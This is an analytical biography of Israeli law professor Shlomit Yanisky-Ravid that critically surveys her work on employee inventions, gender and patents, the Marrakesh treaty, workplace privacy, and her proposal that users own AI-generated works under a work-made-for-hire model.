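# Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid: Career and Work on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence

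## Legal training and early work on employees' inventions, 1984 to 2013

Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid is an Israeli law professor at Ono Academic College, near Tel Aviv, who writes on intellectual property, labour law and artificial intelligence. Readers outside Israel know her mainly for her 2017 "AI work made for hire" model, in which the user of an AI system owns and is responsible for what it produces, roughly as an employer is for an employee's work. Before that, she spent more than a decade working on the rights of human employees, arguing mostly against employers.

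Copyright protects the expression in a text, picture, piece of music or computer program, and it arises as soon as someone creates the work. A patent protects a product or process that is new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person in the field. The inventor must apply for the patent and disclose how the invention works. In exchange, the inventor can stop others from using the invention for a limited term, usually twenty years. The person who creates the work or invention is normally the first owner of the right, and the main exception is for work done as an employee.

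Simmons's *Inventions Made for Hire* (2012) explains how the exception works in the United States. Under copyright law's work made for hire rule, the employer automatically owns whatever employees create within the scope of their jobs. Patent law, with a few exceptions, still requires the inventor to transfer the rights in writing. The difference is smaller in practice because, as Graves points out, many employees sign contracts that give the employer their patentable inventions along with their copyright works. Even without such a contract, an employer can claim the invention of someone it hired to invent. If an employee used the employer's resources, the employer generally gets a "shop right", a free and non-exclusive licence to use the invention.

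Similarly, section 34 of Israel's Copyright Act of 2007 makes the employer the first owner of an employee's work, as Yaakov (2011) explains in *ניהול קניין רוחני* ("Managing Intellectual Property"). The employer also normally owns inventions that employees make in the course of their jobs.

### Degrees, legal practice and Ono

The fullest record of Yanisky-Ravid's early career is her CV on the Ono Academic College site (2011). The CV, most of whose pages are dated February 2013, lists two bachelor's degrees from Bar-Ilan University, in psychology and life sciences (1984 to 1987), and a law degree from Tel Aviv University (1988 to 1992), all cum laude. From 2002 to 2009 she wrote a doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on intellectual property rights in employees' creations and inventions. Her adviser was Daphna Lewinsohn-Zamir, who writes on property law.

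Yanisky-Ravid's CV lists a law degree from Tel Aviv and no Yale doctorate. A later profile from Ono Academic College matches it on both points, and there is no good reason to doubt them. Her member profile at the American Law Institute, a US body of judges, lawyers and academics, is inconsistent. Its list of degrees includes a law degree from Bar-Ilan and a doctorate from Yale, but the text below places the law degree at Tel Aviv and mentions only post-doctoral studies at Yale.

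She trained at the firm of Yigal Arnon in 1993 and 1994, then worked until 1996 as a lawyer for IBM Israel, where her work included computer, internet and intellectual property matters. From 1997 to 1999 she worked in the capital markets administration of Israel Discount Bank. From 1999 to 2002 she wrote more than forty short pieces, mostly on labour law, for "Accountability", a legal column in the business newspaper Globes. One piece from April 2000 dealt with an employee's right to compete with the employer, and another from May 2000 dealt with the employer's rights in an employee's patent, the subject of the dissertation she began two years later. She reports that Justice M. Cheshin of the Israeli Supreme Court cited one of the columns, on exemptions from antitrust law, in a ruling on restraint of trade.

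She began teaching at Ono part time in 1999 and joined the full-time faculty in 2007. Her rank there is unclear. A single entry in her CV lists her as associate professor from 2007 and senior lecturer from February 2011, although associate professor is the higher rank. Ono's later profile uses "senior lecturer" at the top and "associate professor" in the text. According to the profile, she was also the first woman from within Ono's law school to receive the title of associate professor from the Council for Higher Education, but no date is given.

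In 2003 she also founded a centre at Ono for intellectual property rights at work. By her account, it gave employees free legal advice and consulted for government committees and members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. From 2003 to 2010 she ran a centre there for working women with the Israel Women's Network, an advocacy organisation. The centre's staff dealt with unlawful dismissal, sexual harassment, unequal pay and the rights of women inventors. (A short profile from Ono Academic College lists "Women at Work", a project with the "Women's Lobby", which is apparently the same project translated more literally.) In 2006 she founded Ono's Shalom Comparative Legal Research Center, through which she sent scholars to the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law in Lausanne and organised seminars abroad.

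### Women inventors and the definition of an invention

The work on women inventors led to her first long article in English. *Eligible Patent Matter* (Yanisky-Ravid, 2011) starts from a 2005 suggestion by Lawrence Summers, then president of Harvard, that innate differences between men and women might partly explain why so few women hold senior posts in science. Following the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, Yanisky-Ravid asks who gains power when the law distributes benefits according to such differences, and leaves open whether they exist. She also draws on the psychologist Carol Gilligan's idea that a standard can look neutral and still be based on men's lives.

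The standard she means is the threshold test for what can be patented. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires countries to offer patents for inventions "in all fields of technology" that are capable of industrial application, and Israel's statute uses nearly the same words. The US statute covers any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter, with no mention of technology or industry. Her example is a speech therapist who works with children and devises a new diagnostic method. The method may qualify as it stands under the US statute, but under the TRIPS wording the therapist would probably have to tie it to some technology, such as a computer-based tool. Many women work in therapy and teaching and few in engineering, so a rule that limits patents to technology will mostly benefit men, whatever its drafters intended.

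This is why she discussed *Bilski* at length, a US case about a business method in which no judge mentioned gender. In 2008 the federal appeals court that hears patent cases ruled that a process qualifies for a patent only if it depends on a particular machine or transforms an article into a different state or thing. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that this could not be the only test, but it also refused the patent because the method was an abstract idea. Yanisky-Ravid welcomed the ruling but was somewhat uneasy, because almost all the appeals judges had wanted the narrower rule and the Supreme Court had left them room to develop other limits.

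Her evidence was her own count of applications by Israelis at the Israel Patent Office from 2000 to 2005. Women were 1.9 per cent of all applicants, and 5.95 per cent once she left out companies and other organisations. In 36 of the 60 months, no woman applied as the owner of the rights. She compared these numbers with American ones of roughly 10 to 20 per cent and saw the gap as support for her view that the narrow definition keeps women out.

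The comparison is weak. Her Israeli figures count women who applied for themselves and owned the rights, while the official American figure, just over 10 per cent for 1998, counts patents with at least one woman among the inventors, whoever the owner was. *Intellectual Property at the Workplace* (2016), a review by a patent practitioner, reports a closer Israeli equivalent from her later book: women were 13 per cent of the inventors named on employee inventions. On that measure, there is no obvious gap between the two countries to explain. The fields in which women invented do not support her argument much either. Nearly half of the American patents with a woman inventor between 1977 and 1996 were in chemical technologies, and chemistry also counts as technology under TRIPS.

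The speech therapist's difficulty is real whatever the national totals are, so her case for reform does not depend entirely on those statistics. She wants the treaties changed so that other countries adopt the broad American definition, and wants lawmakers then to widen it to cover inventions in education, psychology and social work. She acknowledges that more patents on teaching or therapy could hold back the fields she hopes to advance, because a patent stops other people from using a method without permission. She urges caution but does not explain how to balance this risk against the benefits.

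The gender imbalance has persisted. Marcowitz-Bitton and Sharon, in *Registry Systems as Gatekeepers*, studied over 140,000 patent applications and found that three in four patents named only men and 3 per cent named only women. However, they see the barrier in the patent registries rather than in the definition of an invention.

### Who should own what an employee invents

Yanisky-Ravid concedes in the 2011 article that a wider definition would do little for an inventor whose contract already gives everything to the firm. Ownership at work was her main subject, from her dissertation through a Hebrew article, *A New Look at Employer-Employee Relationships Through the Lens of the Patents* (2010), to three publications that her CV dates to 2013.

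One of the three, *Rethinking Innovation and Productivity Within the Workplace Amidst Economic Uncertainty* (2015), appeared in a Fordham law journal whose online record gives the later year. It is about employee-inventors and the America Invents Act, the 2011 reform that allowed companies to file US patent applications in their own names. She had lectured on this subject at Harvard's Berkman Center in December 2012. She made the economic case most briefly in an article for personnel managers, named after the stew for which Esau sells his birthright in Genesis.

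In *For a Mess of Pottage* (2013), Yanisky-Ravid begins by conceding several arguments for employer ownership. A firm funds many projects knowing that few will succeed, and it can enforce a patent more easily than an individual can. A single owner also avoids what the property scholar Michael Heller called the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource goes to waste because too many people hold rights in it.

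She replies that this account leaves out the employee's incentives. An invention takes effort and talent as well as capital, and a rational employee who expects nothing extra for it has reason to do the minimum, keep good ideas quiet, or leave and found a company. She adds that firms often rely less on patents than on secrecy and reaching the market first, so they may lose less than they fear by giving the inventor a share. Co-owners can also vote by majority or appoint a representative. She therefore considers the firm's loss from sharing small and argues that the gain in inventions could outweigh it.

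Her proposals to managers are fairly modest. The firm may keep the patent where it has good reason to, but the employee should receive payment beyond salary, preferably a percentage of the royalties after expenses. She dismisses a thousand dollars or a weekend holiday as a token. The employee should also keep the right to be named as the inventor. This costs the firm almost nothing, and she thinks it benefits the firm because a respected scientist's name can serve as a mark of quality. She cites the precedent of Germany and the Scandinavian countries, where the law has long required compensation for employee-inventors.

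In her 549-page Hebrew book on intellectual property in the workplace, Yanisky-Ravid examines four justifications for intellectual property. Three favour the employee: the employee did the labour, the invention reflects the employee's personality, and ownership by employees would spread wealth more evenly. Only the argument from economic efficiency favours the employer, and she objects that existing law rests almost entirely on that argument.

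According to the reviewer, she proposes that the inventor should always be the first owner. An employer could acquire an invention only after it exists, through a written agreement about that invention, and only if the employer had a genuine stake in it, for instance because it initiated, supervised or paid for the work. A clause signing over all future inventions would be void, except for a short list of employees, such as researchers, whose job is to invent. Even they would receive a real payment, possibly 40 per cent, following the universities' model, and either side could go to court over the amount. No contract could take away the minimum payment or the right to be recognised as the inventor. An employee who left could continue developing the invention, though the old employer could claim back the cost of the resources. She uses hospital doctors as one of her test cases, arguing that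 what they invent should normally be theirs because their job is to heal. She first intended to give the employee all the rights, but revised the proposal after further discussion.

According to Ono's later profile, her work on the book won a Van Calker award, but the CV lists it as a 2007 research grant to study employees' ownership rights in Lausanne.

The reviewer, who advises Israeli companies on patents, thought the book was fast becoming a core reference in Israel but rejected its main conclusion. Universities were a poor model, the reviewer argued, because they are publicly funded and share royalties to stop engineers and applied scientists from leaving for industry. A company risks its own capital, and would stop funding research if inventors could take the result and repay only expenses. The reviewer predicted that foreign firms would close their Israeli laboratories and that the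 scheme would "probably wipe out Israeli industry", and added that Yanisky-Ravid had overlooked Article 4ter of the Paris Convention, the main international treaty on patents, which already gives inventors the right to be named.

The last point is a clear omission from the book. The forecast of ruin is less convincing, because the reviewer gives no figures for it and Germany has a great deal of industry alongside compulsory payment. But the German example supports only her case for payment. According to the book, no country has adopted the full model, in which the employee owns the invention first and the firm must then bargain for it, so there is no experience to settle the worry about inventors walking away.

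Even payment is contentious in Israel, where a statutory committee can decide what an employee should receive for an invention made on the job. In *איפה הכסף* ("Where Is the Money"), Ben Yishai and Shagan criticise the Supreme Court's *Plurality* ruling for treating the right to payment as one that no contract can waive, which they fear will put off foreign investors. Yanisky-Ravid had urged a position close to the court's.

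Later research gives her claim about incentives some support. In *Does Strengthening the Property Rights of Employee Inventors Spur Innovation?*, Alok and Subramanian (2022) studied "freedom to create" laws, which gave employees property rights over "blue-sky" innovations. US states passed these laws at different times, so they could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Stronger rights for employees fostered innovation where the firm could otherwise "hold up" the employee by exploiting its bargaining position after the inventor had done the work. This fits her picture of the employee who holds back for fear of getting nothing. It is much less informative about projects that a firm plans and pays for itself, which were the ones that worried her critic.

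## Posts at Yale and Fordham and the move to artificial intelligence, 2010 to 2018

By the time her book on the workplace came out in 2013, Yanisky-Ravid was dividing her time between Ono Academic College and two American law schools. According to her CV at Ono, she first went to Fordham Law School in New York as a visiting researcher in September and October 2010, and lectured there to foreign scholars and master's students. The CV also lists her as a visiting professor from 2010, but that entry appears in a list of guest lectures. From 2011 to 2012 she was a postdoctoral visiting researcher at Yale Law School, where she taught two seminars in 2012, one for other visiting researchers and one on law and society in Israel.

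In 2011 she also became a fellow of Yale's Information Society Project (ISP), a research centre on law, technology and society. The CV gives the dates as 2011 to 2013, while her author note in a 2014 article gives 2011 to 2015. Later pages, including a speaker profile from SHRM, an association for personnel managers, give "since 2011" with no end date. Yale most likely kept renewing the fellowship. Her American Law Institute profile lists her as a "Law Professor Research Fellow" at Yale, which could be mistaken for a professorship, but in her articles she usually describes herself as a fellow or visiting fellow.

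Fordham made her a visiting professor in 2012. Later profiles date this post "from 2012" as if it were continuous, but in author notes from 2014 and 2017 she lists only two visits, in 2012 and 2014. In a 2018 profile, Fordham Law described her as a visiting professor who taught in the fall semesters and kept her full-time position at Ono. From 2012 to 2013 she was also a fellow of Fordham's Center on Law and Information Policy (CLIP), which the law professor Joel Reidenberg had founded.

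### A treaty for readers with print disabilities

One of her first projects at the ISP was about blind readers. In 2011 the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, were negotiating an agreement on copyright and people who cannot read ordinary print. They broadly agreed on its purpose but not on its legal form. In a working paper that November, Margot Kaminski and Yanisky-Ravid (2011) argued for a binding treaty ("hard law") over a recommendation that states could ignore ("soft law"). WIPO's members adopted a treaty at Marrakesh in June 2013. The full article, *The Marrakesh Treaty for Visually Impaired Persons* (Kaminski and Yanisky-Ravid, 2014), came out the following spring. By then Kaminski was the ISP's executive director.

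Only about 5 per cent of books in developed countries, and less than 1 per cent in developing countries, existed in formats such as Braille or audio. Copyright contributed to this shortage. Converting a book can infringe the owner's rights, and a charity that wants to convert thousands of titles can seldom afford a licence for each. Only 57 of WIPO's 184 members had a copyright exception for such conversions. Even where one existed, the law might forbid importing converted copies, so charities in different countries each had to convert the same book.

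International law already allowed such exceptions through the "three-step test". A country may permit copying in special cases if the copying does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. But no copyright treaty required any particular exception, and many governments were unsure what the test allowed.

Soft law is usually quicker to negotiate, and it lets states experiment before committing. Kaminski and Yanisky-Ravid thought there was little left to experiment with, since dozens of countries had these exceptions and the rival drafts were already detailed. WIPO's earlier recommendations had clarified trademark treaties that states had already written into national law, but most states had no law on these exceptions to clarify. A binding text would give local campaigners a commitment to hold their governments to, and would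 carry more weight beside the many binding agreements that protect copyright owners. A recommendation could do harm, because governments might adopt it and consider the problem solved.

They also point to the 2006 UN disability convention, which already required countries to ensure that copyright was not an unreasonable barrier for disabled readers. By their count, 160 countries ratified it, and many of them changed nothing. They conclude that adding a soft, or non-binding, instrument would have been useless. But the convention was binding, so its failure is equally good evidence that binding force is not enough. They partly accept this, calling the convention "hard-soft law" because its terms were so general, and they want the new instrument to be detailed as well as binding. It is hard to tell how much detail alone would have achieved.

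The copyright scholar Silke von Lewinski had argued against a treaty that would set minimum exceptions to copyright. She thought one rule would not suit every legal system and the money would be better spent on expert advice to national lawmakers. Her more fundamental objection was that copyright treaties guarantee minimum rights for authors, whereas this one would guarantee minimum exceptions for users. Kaminski and Yanisky-Ravid reply that whatever justifies harmonising copyright across borders also justifies harmonising its exceptions. They attribute the rest of the dispute to von Lewinski's view that users have no rights in copyright, which they reject.

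Christopher Friend, who chaired the World Blind Union's right-to-read campaign, circulated the working paper shortly before a meeting of WIPO's copyright committee and recommended it as material for the negotiations. It is unknown whether the paper changed any government's mind. The United States had wanted a recommendation first and accepted a treaty by December 2012, but several Latin American and African governments had been pressing for a treaty throughout.

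### Employees' privacy online

She soon wrote about the workplace again, this time about what employers may read on social networks. Yanisky-Ravid (2014) argues that applicants and employees keep a right to privacy even in what they post openly. Protection under US law depends on whether the person could expect privacy, which is difficult to claim for a public post, and consent is inferred from the firm's own policies. In her view, this leaves applicants and employees with almost no privacy in what they post.

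Several of her reasons are practical. The networks' privacy policies mislead people, who are also poor judges of the risk. People cannot control what other users post about them, and applicants are in no position to bargain with an employer. Screening can also conflict with antidiscrimination law. Her more unusual reason comes from psychology, the subject of one of her first degrees. According to her "balloon theory", people need a private sphere that surrounds them everywhere, including in public places and online.

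She proposes a standard called "Least Invasive Means", which would require the employer's search to be proportionate and comply with antidiscrimination law. The employer would also have to be open about the search, obtain informed consent and give the person a chance to respond.

The practical reasons are more persuasive than the balloon. They explain well enough why an applicant should not lose a job over a photograph that somebody else posted. The balloon is needed for the harder case, in which people knowingly publish something about themselves, but a need for privacy does not obviously outweigh their choice to publish it. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an employer can look at an open page without anyone noticing. The legal publisher West selected the article as one of the best of 2014 on entertainment, publishing or the arts, according to her teaching page at the University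 of Lausanne.

### Distributive justice

Her book had included a fairer spread of wealth among its four justifications for intellectual property, and four years later she wrote an article on that idea. Yanisky-Ravid (2017), in *The Hidden Though Flourishing Justification of Intellectual Property Laws*, starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or position. Rawls thought they would first choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would then accept inequalities only if these worked to everyone's advantage and were attached to positions open to all. Yanisky-Ravid applies the exercise to inventions, arguing that people who did not know whether they would be employers, inventors or investors would want rules that protect the weaker side.

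She builds on a distinction by the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski to describe two existing views of how distributive justice relates to intellectual property. In the first view, they conflict, because a system that relies on prices favours those who can pay. In the second, distributive justice helps to explain a few parts of the law, such as fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission.

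Her own "third approach" is a historical argument. She reads the US Constitution's provision for exclusive rights for authors and inventors themselves as a distributive choice in their favour. She argues that courts and policymakers, encouraged by interested parties, later reinterpreted the law in terms of economic efficiency. Her main example, from her earlier research, is employees' inventions. By her figures, employees make 80 to 90 per cent of US inventions, yet the courts uphold the contracts that sign their rights away in advance.

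The history is doubtful, because the constitutional clause states the purpose of the rights as "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and she quotes these words herself as the basis of the economic view. Someone who only wanted more inventions would also give inventors the first claim. There is also a difficulty with using Rawls, whose theory is about society as a whole. A salaried engineer is seldom among society's worst-off members, while a patient who cannot afford a patented drug may be. She accepts that intellectual property law promotes equality only within its own field, which is a large concession for an argument based on Rawls.

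Her argument is stronger on international law, where governments have said whom they want to help. Besides the Marrakesh treaty, she discusses negotiations on traditional knowledge, a subject on which she had served as an Israeli expert at WIPO since 2010. Her other example is a WIPO consortium whose members share research on neglected tropical diseases and supply the resulting products royalty-free to poorer countries. She wants American lawmakers to learn from these schemes.

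She also calls the theory "almost entirely overlooked", which is an exaggeration. In January 2018 the law blog Written Description (2018) listed her article in a bibliography on intellectual property and distributive justice with several others, including a 2014 article on distributive theories of copyright that she cites herself. Her contribution was the claim that distribution came first and efficiency later.

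### The move to AI

Her 2013 CV does not list AI among her lectures, publications or research interests. The first dated signs of it are from 2016, when Yale held a workshop on AI and robots and a seminar took place in London. Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez (2018) thank the participants in both events in *Copyrightability of Artworks Produced by Creative Robots and Originality*. In the first footnote of *Generating Rembrandt* (Yanisky-Ravid, 2024), a reprint of her best-known 2017 article, she thanks her Fordham class for its comments, as well as workshops at Yale, WIPO in Geneva, the University of Urbino in Italy and the British Institute of International and Comparative Law in London.

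She helped run some of these discussions as well as speaking at them. Her research centre at Ono was a partner in the Yale workshop, and by 2018 she had organised a summer event at Yale for seven years in a row. The first was apparently a two-day seminar on access to knowledge in July 2012, where she spoke about women and intellectual property. The 2018 event was called "The ABCs of Modern Technological Challenges: AI, Blockchain, Cyber and More".

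She does not explain in these sources why she turned to AI. In the Fordham profile she compares the field to a new continent, but that better explains why she stayed in it than why she entered it. Her colleagues may have influenced her. Both footnotes include thanks to Jack Balkin and Rebecca Crootof of the ISP, and both articles cite Crootof's work on autonomous weapons. The link with her research on employees is also an inference, but a fairly safe one, because her 2017 model borrows the employment relationship, which she had studied since 2002. Surprisingly, this time she wanted the employer to own the work.

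At Fordham she set up a project on AI and intellectual property at CLIP, where she worked with Reidenberg. The launch date is uncertain, but she was leading the project by May 2018, when the student Fannie Law interviewed her for *Episode 51* (Law, 2018) of a podcast from Fordham's intellectual property journal. In the interview she played a jazz piece that an AI system had composed as part of the project. The project also dealt with blockchain, a growing list of digital records best known from cryptocurrencies, and she led it until 2021.

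### Teaching at Fordham

Her first Fordham course, "Beyond Intellectual Property", compared legal systems and theories. By 2018 she had added one on AI and blockchain, which Fordham Law's *Law and Technology* page still lists. She told Fordham Law that lawyers could not rely only on the tools they had learned years ago, and she wanted students to see the technology firsthand before they proposed rules for it. She took them to Tesla, to a New York gallery showing paintings made by AI, and to meet people at AI start-ups. In class they discussed what originality means once a machine replaces the author, and whether intellectual property law had already become irrelevant. Students could also attend the seminar she helped organise each year at WIPO in Geneva.

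She was enthusiastic about all this but also had doubts. In the profile she raised the question of whether machines are better than humans, answered "I don't have an answer for that", and suggested that a combination might be best. She was more definite about the risks of blockchain, which she said could help people counterfeit and pirate art, and could let banks, insurers and sites such as YouTube impose rigid digital contracts on everyone else. She had made much the same complaint about employment contracts.

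Yanisky-Ravid was also planning a moot court with Ron Lazebnik, a clinical professor at Fordham, in which students would argue an invented case. In the case, a robot has developed and registered a patent on its own, and the robot and its programmer both claim to own it. Under the model she had proposed for copyright the year before, the rights would go to the user, not to the robot or its programmer.

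## The 2017 and 2018 articles on works and inventions made by AI

Yanisky-Ravid proposed that model in *Generating Rembrandt*, which the Michigan State Law Review published in 2017. There she calls the present period of advanced, automated and autonomous technology the "3A era", and asks who should own what AI systems make and who should be accountable for the harm they cause. The Trademark Reporter, the journal of the International Trademark Association, reprinted the article in its November and December 2024 issue on AI. A line under the reprint's title reads "2017 Visionary Article in Intellectual Property Law", without naming who gave the award.

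### Machines that paint

Her opening example is e-David, a painting robot at the University of Konstanz in Germany with an arm, five brushes and a camera. It takes photographs, paints from them, and uses visual feedback to choose its next strokes. The article's title comes from The Next Rembrandt, a 2016 project that Motoarca (2024) attributes to the bank ING and the J. Walter Thompson agency in Amsterdam. The project's software analysed almost 350 of Rembrandt's paintings, learned the typical geometry of his faces and generated a new painting in his style.

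Yanisky-Ravid focuses more on neural networks, which learn from examples, than on older "expert systems", which apply rules that people wrote. If a developer gives a network many songs, it breaks them down into small signals and finds patterns without instructions on where to look. Its output changes as it receives new material. The programmer may not know which patterns the network has found and cannot predict the next song.

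She lists ten features of such systems. They can be creative, autonomous, unpredictable, evolving, rational, efficient and goal-directed, and they can collect data, learn and choose freely. She acknowledges that these features overlap. Some are also less impressive than they sound. "Free choice," for example, means only that the system picks the alternative that gives the best result, as any chess program does. Most of her later argument depends on unpredictability, because it separates the programmer from the finished work.

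She is also inconsistent about e-David. In the introduction, she writes that it makes "autonomous and unpredictable decisions" about its pictures. Near the end, she groups it with machines whose creative abilities are all programmed directly by their creators. She thinks its paintings probably qualify for copyright already, because people supply the goal and the feedback, so her model is needed mainly for works made by more advanced networks.

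### Why not the machine or its programmer

Yanisky-Ravid rejects, mostly for practical reasons, the view of some scholars that the AI system itself should hold the rights, either because it resembles a person or because companies already hold rights without being human. A machine cannot sue someone who copies a picture it made, or transfer the right to someone who can. The usual term of copyright depends on the author's lifetime, which a machine does not have. US law grants copyright mainly to encourage people to create, and a machine needs no encouragement. She also fears that machines with their own rights would be harder for people to control.

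The programmer is the more traditional candidate for authorship. Yanisky-Ravid accepts that programmers own their code, but she argues that this gives them no claim to what the code produces, just as a piano maker has no claim to a melody. Their copyright in the software already rewards them. They are also one group among many, along with data suppliers, trainers, people who give feedback, and the system's owner and operator. She calls this the "multi-player" problem and concludes that none of them contributes enough to be the author.

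The piano comparison is weak because a piano composes none of the melody, while an autonomous AI system, by her own account, composes nearly all of it. The comparison would favour the user if the user were the pianist, but in the cases she cares about most, no human has that role. The number of contributors is not decisive either, because they often work for one company, and the work made for hire rule already gives a company what its staff make together. She herself notes that one entity included all the players in The Next Rembrandt.

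### The user as employer

That leaves the user, who may be a person, a firm or a government. The user typically tells the system what to make, takes the financial risk and expects the profit. Yanisky-Ravid thinks the user is usually also in the best position to control the system and sell its works. She draws on the property scholars Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller for the idea that ownership carries duties to others as well as benefits, and on Jack Balkin of Yale for the view that laws about robots should be directed at the people and organisations using them. Her model therefore treats the AI system as the user's creative employee or contractor, and the user owns its works. She had criticised this rule for human employees, but software has no wages or reputation to lose.

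Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines two kinds of work made for hire. One is a work that an employee prepares within the scope of the job. The other is a specially ordered work, usually from a contractor. Both parties must sign a written agreement that this second kind of work is made for hire, and it must belong to one of nine categories: contributions to collective works, parts of films or other audiovisual works, translations, supplementary works, compilations, instructional texts, tests, answer material for tests, and atlases. For both kinds, section 201 treats the hiring party as the author. The copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

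As written, neither definition of a work made for hire covers work by an AI system. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Supreme Court held that "employee" has its ordinary meaning in the law of agency. The factors include who controls the worker's methods and time, and whether the hiring party provides benefits. A program is not an employee in this sense. It also cannot sign an agreement as a contractor, and a single painting is not in any of the nine categories of commissioned work that qualify. Yanisky-Ravid suggests that The Next Rembrandt might count as a compilation or a contribution to a collective work, but this is a strained reading.

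A more basic obstacle is that the rule only determines who counts as the author of a work that can have copyright, and the human authorship requirement excludes works that no person created. She therefore wants Congress to recognise copyright in AI-generated works and add them to the statute as "the tenth missing category". Adding a category would not be enough, because the definition also requires two signatures for a commissioned work, and Congress would have to change that too.

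She concedes that her model has several drawbacks. A record company spends heavily on finding and developing musicians before it earns anything from them, and owning the recordings helps it recover the money. The user of an AI system only has to buy the machine and supply it with materials, and the machine can then work without stopping or being paid. She admits that it may not make sense to create a new legal framework to encourage such cheap production. Refusing copyright would probably take only a clarifying court decision, while her model needs legislation. She also leaves open how the model would apply when a system acts outside its "employment", or in countries such as France, where creative employees keep their rights.

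She thinks the advantages are greater. Under her model, the law would acknowledge that the machine did the creative work, users would have a reason to put AI systems to commercial use, and much of the existing law would remain. Most importantly for her, someone identifiable would be accountable for the result and would therefore have a reason to operate the system carefully.

### A copied photograph

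If a design firm asks an AI system for a poster and the system copies a photographer's picture, the outcome depends on which party the law holds responsible for the copying.

| Responsible party | Who owns what is new in the image | Who pays the photographer |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer | The software company | The software company, which knew nothing about the poster |
| The AI system | The system, which cannot sell or license it | Nobody in practice, because the system has no money |
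| Nobody | Nobody, so anyone may use it | Nobody, so the photographer bears the loss |
| The user | The design firm | The design firm |

The user is the most sensible choice here, because the firm wanted the poster, profits from it and could have checked the image before printing. Ownership is worth little, since US law gives no copyright in any part of a work that uses someone else's material unlawfully.

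But the photographer can sue the firm without Yanisky-Ravid's model. Under existing US law, a firm that prints and distributes an infringing poster is liable even if it did not know about the copying, and regardless of whether anyone owns the new image. The law can therefore leave the image in the public domain and still make the firm pay. Yanisky-Ravid acknowledges that responsibility need not depend on ownership, but she considers it more efficient to give both to the same party. That may be true of an image the firm wants to sell, but it is a weak reason to create a copyright that would not otherwise exist.

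The work made for hire rule only decides who owns a work, so it does not establish liability either. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs under a separate rule of agency law, which generally does not cover independent contractors. She compares an autonomous AI system to an independent contractor. If the comparison held, users would often escape liability for the most autonomous systems, for which she most wants someone to be held accountable.

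A statute could solve this by expressly making the user liable, but it would have to specify when. Yanisky-Ravid rejects strict liability, which applies without fault, as unjust to individuals when a system is unpredictable. She says responsibility under her model can vary with the circumstances and that other parties may sometimes share it. This leaves unclear whether a careful user would have to pay for an accident they could not have foreseen.

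### Earlier proposals and objections

Both main parts of the model had already been proposed. Bridy had suggested in *Coding Creativity* (2012) applying the work made for hire rule to computer-generated works, since it already lets the law name someone other than the creator as the author. *The Evolution of Authorship: Work Made by Code* (Bridy, 2016) returned to the idea. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson had argued in 1985 that the user should own such works, and Robert Denicola had reached a similar conclusion in 2016.

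Yanisky-Ravid cites all three scholars, but she cites Bridy's 2012 article only on other points, such as the requirements for copyright. She also writes that nobody had "seriously considered" the solutions to accountability that copyright law contains. That claim gives her predecessors too little credit. Her own contribution was the emphasis on responsibility, since the user would own the work partly so that someone would be legally accountable.

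Other writers have used the same rule to reach different owners. Hristov wants to reinterpret "employee" and "employer" in the existing statute so that AI programmers and owners get the rights, arguing that this is essential for the industry's development. Jung (2020), in *Do Androids Dream of Copyright?*, would treat the AI system as the author in fact and the programmer as the author in law. This disagreement is a serious problem for the employment comparison, which explains how someone other than the creator can own a work but not who the employer is. To identify the employer, Yanisky-Ravid has to rely on her arguments about control and benefit, which would be just as good without the comparison.

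The most obvious objection is that software cannot take a job or sign a contract. The US Copyright Office later gave this reason to the computer scientist Stephen Thaler when he tried to rely on the work-made-for-hire rule. Yanisky-Ravid had already answered that the law must change, which is reasonable for a reformer to say but would not help anyone in court under the present statute. If Congress is going to change the law anyway, it does not need to treat a program as an employee. The United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act of 1988 gives a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation, and a court could apply that rule directly to a user.

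The objection about incentives is harder to answer, and she makes much of the case for it herself. She writes that if machines can produce pleasing art without limit, there is no risk of a shortage even without copyright, and protecting their works would mainly restrict the public's enjoyment of them. She replies that the user still needs a reason to run the system, distribute the works and prevent infringements. But people will run a cheap system for its useful output anyway, and liability alone gives them a reason to be careful, so the incentive argument seems to favour the public domain.

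Another objection is that she exaggerates how autonomous these systems are. In *Authors and Machines* (2019), Ginsburg and Budiardjo describe AI systems as only "apparently" creative and look for the author among the people who design or use them. If neither group has contributed enough, Ginsburg and Budiardjo call the work "authorless". On this view, users are authors under ordinary copyright law if they shape the work, but have no claim to it if they contribute almost nothing.

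Yanisky-Ravid would reply that the programmer can neither predict nor fully understand what a neural network produces. But unpredictability does not show that a machine is independent, and the law already allows a good deal of it in human work. She cites a 1951 ruling in which a federal appeals court said that even a variation a copyist makes when startled by thunder may be distinctive enough to protect. Later image generators, which turn a short request into a finished picture, fit her description much better than e-David. They make it more plausible that no human is the author, but they also weaken the user's claim to a reward.

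### Inventions without patents

*Generating Rembrandt* would give AI-made works to the user of the AI system, but "When Artificial Intelligence Systems Produce Inventions" argues that inventions made autonomously by AI systems should not be patentable. Yanisky-Ravid published the second article with Xiaoqiong (Jackie) Liu in the Cardozo Law Review in 2018. In the moot court case she was planning at Fordham, neither the robot nor its programmer would get the patent.

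The reasoning is very similar to that of the copyright article. Yanisky-Ravid and Liu list eight features of AI systems, most of which also appear in that article, and conclude that such systems can invent without a human inventor. They describe the many people who help develop a system and argue that searching for a single inventor among them is no longer meaningful. They also find that the usual justifications for intellectual property, including the need for incentives, do not apply.

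Companies could profit from these inventions in other ways, such as using electronic controls to limit access, signing licence agreements with customers or reaching the market first. Yanisky-Ravid had made much the same point in 2013 about firms with human inventors. The two authors believe these tools can promote both innovation and public disclosure. The claim about disclosure is doubtful, because a company that relies on restricting access has a reason to keep its method secret, while a patent applicant has to explain it.

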